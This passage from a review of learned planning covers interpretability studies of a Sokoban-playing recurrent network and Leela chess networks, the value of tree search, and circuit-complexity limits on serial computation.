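Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the map. They argue that earlier designs, including the DRC, only suit tasks with a complete view from above. Their network applies a recurrent unit of two ordinary linear layers several times before each action, starting from a blank memory. Across 31 tasks, networks that applied the unit more times generally performed better with the same number of weights. The gains were considerable on long-horizon tasks but slight on navigation tasks. After training on nearby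 goals, these networks also reached distant goals more often than standard networks with up to five times as many weights.

So repeated computation can help without a grid-shaped memory, but it is less clear whether it produces planning in such networks. Bush and colleagues had left open in 2025 whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The recurrent unit's biggest lead over other networks was on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch flips the switches next to it. The order of the presses doesn't matter, so a network can solve the puzzle by working out which switches to press, without considering a sequence of moves.

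## What happens inside the Sokoban network while it thinks?

Thinking steps might help the DRC simply by giving it time to make sense of a complicated board. To find out what the network does with that time, two teams each examined the inside of a trained DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for two billion. The teams shared one member and used similar probes, but disagreed about whether the network searches.

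### A plan laid out on the board

Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict future box pushes and another to predict whether the player will later step onto a square, and from which side. They scored both by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. On the network's second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. On the raw board, the same probe scored 0.31 for one direction and 0 for the other three.

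Giving the probe information from the surrounding squares as well barely improved its score, so the network stores the information about a square at that square. When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form paths from boxes to targets. Within the first few moves, these paths often make up a solution to the whole level. The box paths contain far fewer mistakes than the player's path, where most errors are in the walking between pushes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans the pushes first and then plans the walking to fit them.

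The plan extends far ahead. Using a similar probe, Taufeeque and colleagues correctly read at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### How the plan grows

Researchers call each run through the DRC's three layers a tick. Bush and colleagues read the plan after successive ticks on simple levels they had designed. Some chains of arrows grew forwards from a box towards a target, while others grew backwards from a target until they met a box or another chain. Several chains could grow during the same tick, because a convolution updates every square at once.

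The network also revised some plans that would have failed. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor. The player could not have got behind the box to finish the push, and the box would have cut off another part of the level. Over the next few ticks, the arrows moved to a longer route that worked. In another level, two boxes initially had paths to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and after three ticks the other box's path switched to a free target. Bush and colleagues chose these examples by eye, so they show that the network can revise a plan but not how often it does.

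For a broader measure, they gave the agent five thinking steps on 1,000 levels and compared the plan after each of the 15 extra ticks with what the agent later did. The match improved as the ticks went on. This only means that the plan settled, since an agent can also settle on a bad plan and carry it out faithfully. A test with corridors gives better evidence that the time goes into working out consequences. The levels looked something like this:

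```
# # # # # # # # # #
# . . . # # # # # #
# . . . # # # # # #
# . P B x . . C y #
# . . . # # # # # #
# # # # # # # # # #
```

The player, P, can push box B onto target x immediately, but B then blocks the corridor and the player can never reach box C. The player has to push B aside, walk down the corridor to push C onto y, and come back for B.

If the plan grows backwards from the far end of the corridor at a limited speed, the network should need more time for longer corridors. Bush and colleagues made 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths. To solve at least half of the levels at a given length, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps at length 10 and three at length 14. In the longest levels, the probe showed the player's path growing back from C towards the entrance. Once the path reached x, the plan changed from pushing B there to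 pushing B aside. A rule of thumb about not blocking entrances would explain the correct choice, but not why it takes more time in longer corridors.

### Rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan to see whether the agent would follow the edited version. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. Without the edit, the agent took the short route. The edit added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route at every step. It also added the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

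| Edited layer | Longer walk: probe weights | Longer walk: random weights | Longer push: probe weights | Longer push: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random-weight results for walking are averages over only five sets of weights, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Even so, the probe weights did much better in every column, and the difference for pushes on the third layer is hard to attribute to chance.

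Edits could also replace thinking time. On another 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without thinking steps and most with a few. Bush and colleagues gave it no extra time but added one arrow to its plan, at the square equivalent to x, to indicate that the player would step there on the way into the corridor. When they made this edit on the second layer, the agent often pushed the first box aside and solved the level. Writing the correct push onto the box did no better on that layer than an edit with random weights, but it worked well on the third. They infer that the network detects conflicts between plans at the second layer or between the second and the third.

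Taufeeque and colleagues used a harder test, editing single decisions on difficult standard levels. They found that adding the probe's weights was not enough and that they had to set the strength of each direction precisely. Their edits to a box's direction changed its move as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously getting the box stuck. Edits to the player's direction succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count.

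This is far below the success rates of over 90% for walking in the first study. The levels in that study let the player choose freely between two routes, whereas on a hard level the player's path depends mostly on which box has to move next. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the box plan controls behaviour and that the player's path largely follows from it.

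### Walking in circles

Giving Taufeeque and colleagues' network six thinking steps at the start raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and going beyond 16 steps lowered it slightly. Levels that needed more thinking tended to have longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without that time. With six thinking steps, it placed the first three boxes later and the last one sooner. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from waiting until the plan is ready before making a push that can't be undone.

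The network also delays without being forced to. Sometimes the player walks in a loop and returns to the same square without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Pacing leaves the board unchanged and loses points. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels, and most began within the first five moves.

If pacing gives the network time to plan, it should happen when the plan is poor, and it does. The plan's F1 score averaged 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in other games. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step inside loops and 0.60 outside them. But a worse plan has more room to improve, so the faster improvement doesn't by itself show that pacing has a purpose.

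Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tested whether other forms of extra thinking time could replace pacing. Forcing the network to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops. In another test, they made the network stand still when it was about to start a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed the same route as before for at least 30 moves, the median length of a whole solution on the training levels. *Pacing Outside the Box*, an earlier write-up by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), reported that 82% of loops disappeared when the network was given matching thinking time.

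The researchers also trained new networks that could choose to stand still. The penalty for moving was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the networks did it, but the total time they spent standing still or walking in loops stayed roughly constant. If the loops were only clumsy navigation, reducing the penalty for standing still should not have made them less common. A small share of the loops may still be accidental, since some remained in every test.

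Taufeeque and colleagues call most pacing deliberate. Their tests support this in that training rewarded the delay, but they don't show that the network has a separate signal to wait until the plan is ready. A probe for whether the player was in a loop scored an F1 of 31%, not much better than the 12.8% from always answering yes. Pacing might simply be how the player moves while no push is represented strongly enough in the plan.

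### When the plan appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million training steps, and trained new probes on each copy. The copies that solved more levels with five thinking steps were also the ones whose plans the probes could read clearly. This is weaker evidence than the edits, because many abilities improve early in training, but it is what one would expect if the network used the extra time to work on the plan.

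Taufeeque and colleagues followed the benefit of thinking time over a much longer period of training. Most of it appeared within the first 70 million steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Without extra thinking time, the network solved 48% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 77% after two billion, so the smaller benefit doesn't mean it was losing the ability to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learned when to take extra time on its own on medium levels, so forcing it to think added less.

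### From arrows to weights

A probe can find a pattern that predicts behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the network produces that pattern. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the mechanism. The network has three layers with 32 numbers per square in each, which gives 96 channels, each a sheet of numbers the size of the board. They inspected each channel and found that 59 store parts of the plan, and named these path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will get pushed right. Another 16 channels hold information such as the positions of targets or the player's next move, and the other 21 had no clear meaning.

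To check these labels, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing path channels directly also controlled behaviour better than editing with probes, changing the player's move in 53.2% of cases compared with 20.7%.

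Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and then moves to a short-term one.

The plan grows through what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, small grids of weights that pass activity from one square to the next. If R(c) is the "box right" activity in column c of some row, a simplified version of the update is

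R_new(c) = a · R(c − 1) + b · R(c + 1) + turns − obstacles

with a and b positive. The first term extends a path forwards: a box pushed right from column c − 1 arrives in column c, where the next push right can start. The second term extends a path backwards from a target, because a box that has to leave column c + 1 going right can get there by a push from column c. The real network does this through several gates at once. The kernels thus encode the fact that a push moves a box by one square.

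The "turns" term lets a path change direction. Its weights are smaller than a and b, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. The "obstacles" term stops paths at walls, boxes and targets by adding negative activity there.

The same kernels can remove a path that fails. In one 20-by-20 level, a path growing back from the target reached a fork and followed one branch until it hit a wall. Negative activity spread from that wall back along the path to the fork, and the other branch then grew and led to the solution. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activity at the wall positive instead, the path stayed and the plan ran through the wall. They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels where part of a path had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. The edit prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term channels,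 where negative activity also has other uses.

The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square. When a box has two equally good routes, both are active at first, but the slightly stronger one shuts the other down within a couple of steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This competition developed after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total and well within the period when thinking time began to help. Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

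Taufeeque and colleagues still can't explain what makes the network switch from one box to another and back, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Where long paths fail

The kernels apply the same weights at every square, so they should work on a board of any size, but the DRC's final layers accept only ten-by-ten boards, the size it trained on. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a small readout that picks a move from the plan. The network then solved 64 of 484 human-designed levels that were more than ten squares long in both directions. One of these levels needed 128 thinking steps.

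The network failed on some levels that were long but otherwise simple. On a zig-zag level, where the player has to push boxes up and down through a series of lanes, it solved boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on boards of 16 by 16 and larger, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

The plan-extension kernels explain why. Activity fades as it passes from square to square, and on a 40-by-40 version of the level with the fork, the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares. More time can't help if the signal disappears before it arrives. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that carry the plan forward by 1.2, the network solved the 40-by-40 level and zig-zags up to 25 by 25. (The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its appendix shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at that setting.)

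The repair is strong evidence that they had found the right mechanism, since they worked out from the weights what to change and did not retrain the network. It also shows how far the network is from a conventional planning program, which would work on a larger board without adjustment. The DRC learned a general procedure, but training tuned its strength to the distances found on small boards.

### Does the network search?

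Bush and colleagues compare the DRC's procedure to bidirectional search, a standard method that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two paths meet. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in a 2024 study, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They saw it drop one plan for another but found no sign that it assigned values to competing plans, which their definition of search requires.

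The researchers had used probes to look for values the network might assign to different plans. A probe that used the whole board could reproduce the network's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the player still had to step on. A probe that used one square at a time did worse, and its outputs showed no pattern that matched the values of different plans. The amount of thinking time a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it.

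In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues come closer to Bush and colleagues' view. They describe paths that grow from both ends, get pruned and compete, and suggest that a path's strength works somewhat like a value. They even present the DRC as an example of a mesa-optimiser, though in the abstract they more cautiously call the procedure "planning-like".

One of their experiments shows that the network favours the path that connects first, or most strongly, and doesn't compare lengths. They built a level with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, and started the network with both paths already drawn except for the last two squares. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. In normal play, all paths start growing at the same time and at about the same speed, so the network usually chooses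 the shortest anyway.

Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation the definition requires. Breadth-first search extends every route at the same rate and returns the first one that reaches the goal. It is a search algorithm even though it never scores routes. The DRC similarly finds a path for a box by developing several partial paths, dropping the ones that turn out to be blocked and keeping one that connects. The absence of values is therefore a weak reason to deny that the DRC searches for routes.

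The network may not compare complete solutions to a level. Nobody has found it holding two and choosing the better one, and some of its failures suggest that it settles for the first that seems to work. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall in the middle of a level to open a shorter route, the plan sometimes switched to that route and sometimes didn't. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network treats some paths as finished and stops working on them. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a level on which the agent tries forever to put two boxes on the same target.

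The evidence that the network plans is stronger than the evidence that it performs full search. In the corridor levels, the network forms a plan, extends it far enough to reveal a bad consequence, and changes its next move as a result. This meets the definition of planning used here, even though the network evaluates plans mostly by checking whether paths are possible and compatible.

### Beyond the DRC

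Sokoban suits this kind of plan unusually well because boxes and targets give paths obvious start and end points. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Their usual probe for the player's future path found little, but one that covered only the next 16 steps found a readable path, often leading towards a power pill or a ghost the player could eat. They did not test whether editing the path changes what the player does, so the result is preliminary.

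Both teams also found plans in Sokoban networks without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe that read all the layers of a ResNet at once. It predicted the directions of future pushes with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the DRC, although they tested the DRC on harder levels. Unlike the DRC's plan, the ResNet's did not improve over the first few moves of a game, because the ResNet has no memory between moves and so cannot continue working on an earlier plan.

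In Bush and colleagues' ResNet, which has 24 blocks of layers, the plan develops from layer to layer instead. The box plan was most readable around block 10 and the player's path around block 16, which fits their idea that the network plans the pushes first. Edits with the probe's weights also steered this network. They worked very well at the first block, even though the probes read the plan more accurately in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that a plan is easiest to change before it is fully formed.

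A network can form a plan in a single forward pass, but it has to finish within a fixed number of layers. After two billion training steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet solved 59% of medium levels, while their DRC solved 77% with less than half as many weights.

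## Do chess networks look ahead, and what does built-in search add?

In chess, an opponent chooses every second move, so a plan has to work against the opponent's replies. Researchers can also compare a chess network with strong hand-written search programs. Much of the research concerns Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero that runs a neural network inside a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search.

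### One pass, one move

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and keeps 768 numbers for each. In each of its 15 layers, 24 attention heads pass information between squares, and each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that sets how much information each square takes from every other. After the last layer, the network scores a move from square a to square b using only the numbers at those two squares. It then converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities, called its policy. The network has no loops, so it applies the same 15 layers to every position, whether the position is quiet or contains a forced checkmate.

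Even so, the network alone has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. These ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the possible points. Ratings are useful mainly for comparing players in the same pool.

### Swapping in a different board

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead in positions that probably require it. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve. They also removed those that the main network got wrong, since there would be no reason to expect it to represent the correct line. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

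For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, in a way that changed Leela's top move but barely changed the weaker network's output. They ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the correct move then became much less likely, the replaced activations had held information Leela needed.

They measured the damage in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Replacing the activations at the third move's target square (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's target and the altered square, the most damaging square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. The network therefore relied on a square that mattered mainly because of a move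 two turns later.

One attention head seems to carry this information back to the present move. Zeroing only the weight that links the third move's target square to the first's lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. This suggests that the network computes what the piece would do after reaching that square.

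A probe that compared pairs of squares also identified the third move's target with 92% accuracy, against 15% on a network with random weights. The probe received the first move's target, and every puzzle had one clear best line that Leela had solved, so 92% is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary positions. The puzzles also contained unusually many sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

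### Further ahead, and more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. In most types of puzzle, the fifth move's target square also affected the choice of the first move. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, because the probe's accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network. "Seven moves ahead" counts both players' moves, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth.

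The effects depended on the pattern of squares. They were strongest when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere, whether at the start of the line or later. A general procedure would reuse one mechanism at different depths in this way. But a mechanism that responds mainly to certain patterns could also be an elaborate set of rules of thumb, and Cruz says the experiments can't show which it is.

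Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz found 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the third move of line B often made the network more likely to choose A, and vice versa. This is good evidence that the network represents both lines and that their later moves affect its choice. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines directly, because the probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability.

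In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the layers of a newer Leela network into simpler features and traced which ones supported each candidate move. The pathways for different moves were largely parallel. If each pathway works out where its own line of play leads, choosing the move with the highest score at the end would be a shallow kind of search, even though no step checks one line against another.

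### Finding the move and not playing it

In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White could checkmate immediately, but the network assigned that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced this error to features that gave too much weight to defence.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) switched off what later layers add so they could read a policy from every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but lost that rank in a later one. Using nearly the same filters as the earlier study, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

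The network seemed to look ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network's second output, the value, estimates who will win, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

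The network usually chose a quiet move, while most of the correct moves were sacrifices, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They edited the activations near the end of the network to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, and the edited network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But it also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before. Some of the gain may therefore come from more aggressive play, which these puzzles reward.

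Removing the late layers makes the network much weaker. A policy read after 12 of the 15 layers has a rating of 1117, compared with 2268 for the full network. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), training a newer Leela network further on puzzles alone gave the largest tactical gains in the study but lowered its rating by about 260 points. Training it through self-play without search instead raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. Because puzzle skill can improve while playing strength falls, the look-ahead studies, which rely almost entirely on puzzles, establish that the network can look ahead but not how much of its strength in ordinary games comes from doing so.

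### How tree search uses a network

In AlphaZero and the full Leela engine, Monte Carlo tree search runs in rounds called simulations, each of which follows moves down the tree from the current position. At a position s, the program takes the move a with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and P is the probability the policy gives it. N(s) and N(s,a) count visits to the position and the move, and c is a constant. When the program reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average Q for every move on the path. After a set number of simulations, the program plays the most visited move.

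This lets the search favor a move that the policy initially gave a low probability. Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. A quiet move has a policy probability of 0.60, 90 visits and an average of 0.50. A sacrifice has a probability of 0.05, nine visits and an average of 0.55. The quiet move scores 0.50 + 0.60 × 10/91 ≈ 0.57, while the sacrifice scores 0.55 + 0.05 × 10/10 = 0.60, so the next simulation follows the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's search recovers forgotten puzzles if it runs for long enough, but needs more simulations because the final layer gives the right move a low probability.

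The search also trains the network. The engine plays against itself, the policy learns to match the share of search visits each move received, and the value learns to predict the result of the game. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training target would have favored that move if such positions had come up in training.

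Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban networks that planning can arise without a planner to copy. Nobody designed Leela's layers to look ahead, but it learned by imitating a program that does, while the Sokoban networks learned from reward alone. Leela's look-ahead does count against one prediction in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, that built-in search leaves little pressure for a network to learn search of its own, because training to imitate a search evidently creates that pressure.

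MuZero runs a similar search over its learned model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this model only has to predict the rewards, values and likely moves that the search uses, and doesn't have to reproduce the screen.

### What the search is worth

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. "Value only" means choosing moves with the value output instead of the policy.

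| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per move | 2935 | 100% |

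Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. A player with a 566-point lead is expected to score about 96%. A gain this large suggests that Leela's network doesn't search well by itself. The network does look ahead, but not well enough to replace a search through hundreds of positions.

The transformer in the table is the best-known "searchless" chess network. Ruoss and colleagues took ten million human games and had Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these evaluations from the resulting 15.3 billion examples. To play, it rates each legal move and picks the one with the highest rating. Memorization can't explain how well it plays, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

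The network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Miłosz and colleagues think the label is too strong because nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Several moves would all get a winning chance near 100%, and because the network keeps no memory of its earlier moves, it could switch between winning plans without completing any. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish, a search program, choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99%.

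Newer networks play better without search. The best one in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reached 2374 with its policy and 2466 with its value, on a scale that gives the 2024 transformer 2299. The value rating is about level with AlphaZero using 400 simulations in the earlier tournament. Search still helps strong networks. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), a language model trained on game records reached an estimated 2923 without search. Tree search raised this to 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000, or about 50 points for each doubling in that range. The search also used the model instead of coded rules to work out the next position, which the model predicted correctly in at least 99.6% of test cases.

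### Paying during training or during play

If training can teach a network some of what search does, training and search should be partly interchangeable. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style agents and then varied how much they searched during play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes that every agent had used 64 search positions per move in training, so the differences came from the search during play.

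Ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search. An agent that had to search 1,500 positions per move would need to search only about 100 to play equally well after ten times the training, so the extra training reduces total compute if the agent plays enough games. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play across all positions.

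He also found that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of 120 Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work that found similarly regular gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. The amount of search needed to replace a given amount of training may still differ in other games.

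Outside board games, search during play can matter much less. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2020) changed or removed parts of MuZero's planning in a range of environments. In most of them, search helped mainly during training, by giving the policy better targets and generating more useful experience. Shallow planning often did as well as deep planning. Search during play improved performance in unfamiliar situations only slightly, and only when the learned model was very accurate.

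This is consistent with the chess results. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. If so, a good policy makes few mistakes there for search to correct. Search can help more in chess, where overlooking one reply can lose the game.

### Should designers build planning in?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the best-known case for doing so. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent with a learned world model and a cost module, which scores how bad a state is. The agent chooses its actions by solving an optimisation problem each time:

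choose a₁, …, a_T to minimise C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where each s_t is the model's prediction from s_(t−1) and a_t.

This kind of agent learns its model in training, but its designers build in the optimisation. It can spend longer on harder problems, and it needs only a new cost function to pursue a new goal, whereas a network that maps situations directly to actions may need retraining.

Chess supports the first advantage. The search finds many moves that the network overlooks or overrides, and more of them when it has more time. But chess also makes built-in planning look better than it would in many other settings, because the rules are exact and the result is clear. A kitchen robot has to plan with a model that is sometimes wrong, and its search may pick a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it will go well. Hamrick and colleagues' finding about accuracy suggests that this is a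 serious limitation.

The chess network built by Ruoss and colleagues only partly supports the view that general training will make built-in search unnecessary. They hold a version of this view, and take the network as evidence that large transformers can approximate sophisticated algorithms in general. But the network didn't fully match Stockfish, and going from 16 layers to 32 with the number of weights held fixed brought no improvement. The network learned much of what Stockfish's search had found, but people had to build that search first, and producing the training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time.

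LeCun's proposal includes this step too. Because planning every action is slow, his agent would also train a fast policy to imitate the planner's choices and use it in familiar situations. AlphaZero also trains a policy to imitate its search, but then uses that policy to guide further search. Monroe and colleagues' network learned from the games of an earlier Leela engine that used search, and it plays well without any. When Leela used the network to guide its search, it was more than 100 points stronger than with an older network of about the same size. Versions of Leela that used such networks beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

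## Why does planning need serial steps?

A planner with enough processors could examine thousands of chess positions at once, but it can't judge a reply until it knows the position in which that reply would be played. How much extra processors can make up for a lack of serial steps depends on the problem.

Suppose each of 1,024 towns has a single one-way road to another town, and a traveller wants to know where they will end up after taking 1,024 roads in a row. Following the roads one at a time takes 1,024 look-ups. A team with one member in each town needs only ten rounds. In the first round, each member asks the colleague in the next town where that town's road leads, and so learns where two roads lead. In the second round, each member asks the colleague at that destination, who also knows where two roads lead, and so learns where four lead. The number of roads doubles each round, so after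 ten rounds everyone knows where 2^10 = 1,024 roads lead.

If towns can have several roads, the problem is reachability, or whether any route leads from one town to another. Doubling still works, but each round requires trying every town as a midpoint between every pair, which is about a billion combinations. Planning includes this problem. In Sokoban, for example, we can treat every arrangement of a level as a town and every legal move as a road. The level is solvable if a finished arrangement is reachable from the start.

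Doubling fails for some other chains. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries defines the rule. A table for jumping two steps ahead has to cover five cells and needs 32 entries. For ten steps it needs 2^21, or about two million. The list for the towns doesn't grow this way, because it has 1,024 destinations however many steps ahead it reaches. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Rule 110 as a simple example of a process that parallel computation can't speed up much.

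### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Computational complexity theorists model parallel computation with circuits of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if at least half are. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Adding and multiplying numbers are both in TC0.

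A transformer with a fixed number of layers falls within this class. Each attention head takes a weighted average over the tokens, and the rest of the layer does simple arithmetic on each token separately. Majority gates can add up any number of terms in constant depth, so a layer needs the same number of gate levels for a prompt of 100 tokens as for one of a million. Stacking 80 layers makes the circuit deeper, but its depth doesn't grow with the prompt. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on this theorem, which assumes that the number of digits kept for each activation grows at most logarithmically with the input length.

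The theorem doesn't show that any planning problem lies outside TC0. The argument for that uses complete problems. A problem in a class is complete for that class if every other problem in the class can be easily translated into it, so a method for solving it would solve them all. Reachability with one-way links is complete for a class called NL, so if TC0 contained reachability it would contain all of NL, which few theorists believe. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a harder case, choosing the best actions in a world with chance events. Under widely held conjectures, circuits of polynomial size can't solve this problem in a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

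These conjectures may be very hard to prove. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), nobody has identified a specific problem that threshold circuits of more than a small constant depth can't solve. For general circuits, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that the best established lower bound for a specific problem is about 3.1 gates per input bit, which a recent preprint raises to 3.5. Yet almost all functions need exponentially many gates. Progress may still come quickly. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about circuits that add and multiply which had been open since the 1970s. That result doesn't settle which problems are in TC0.

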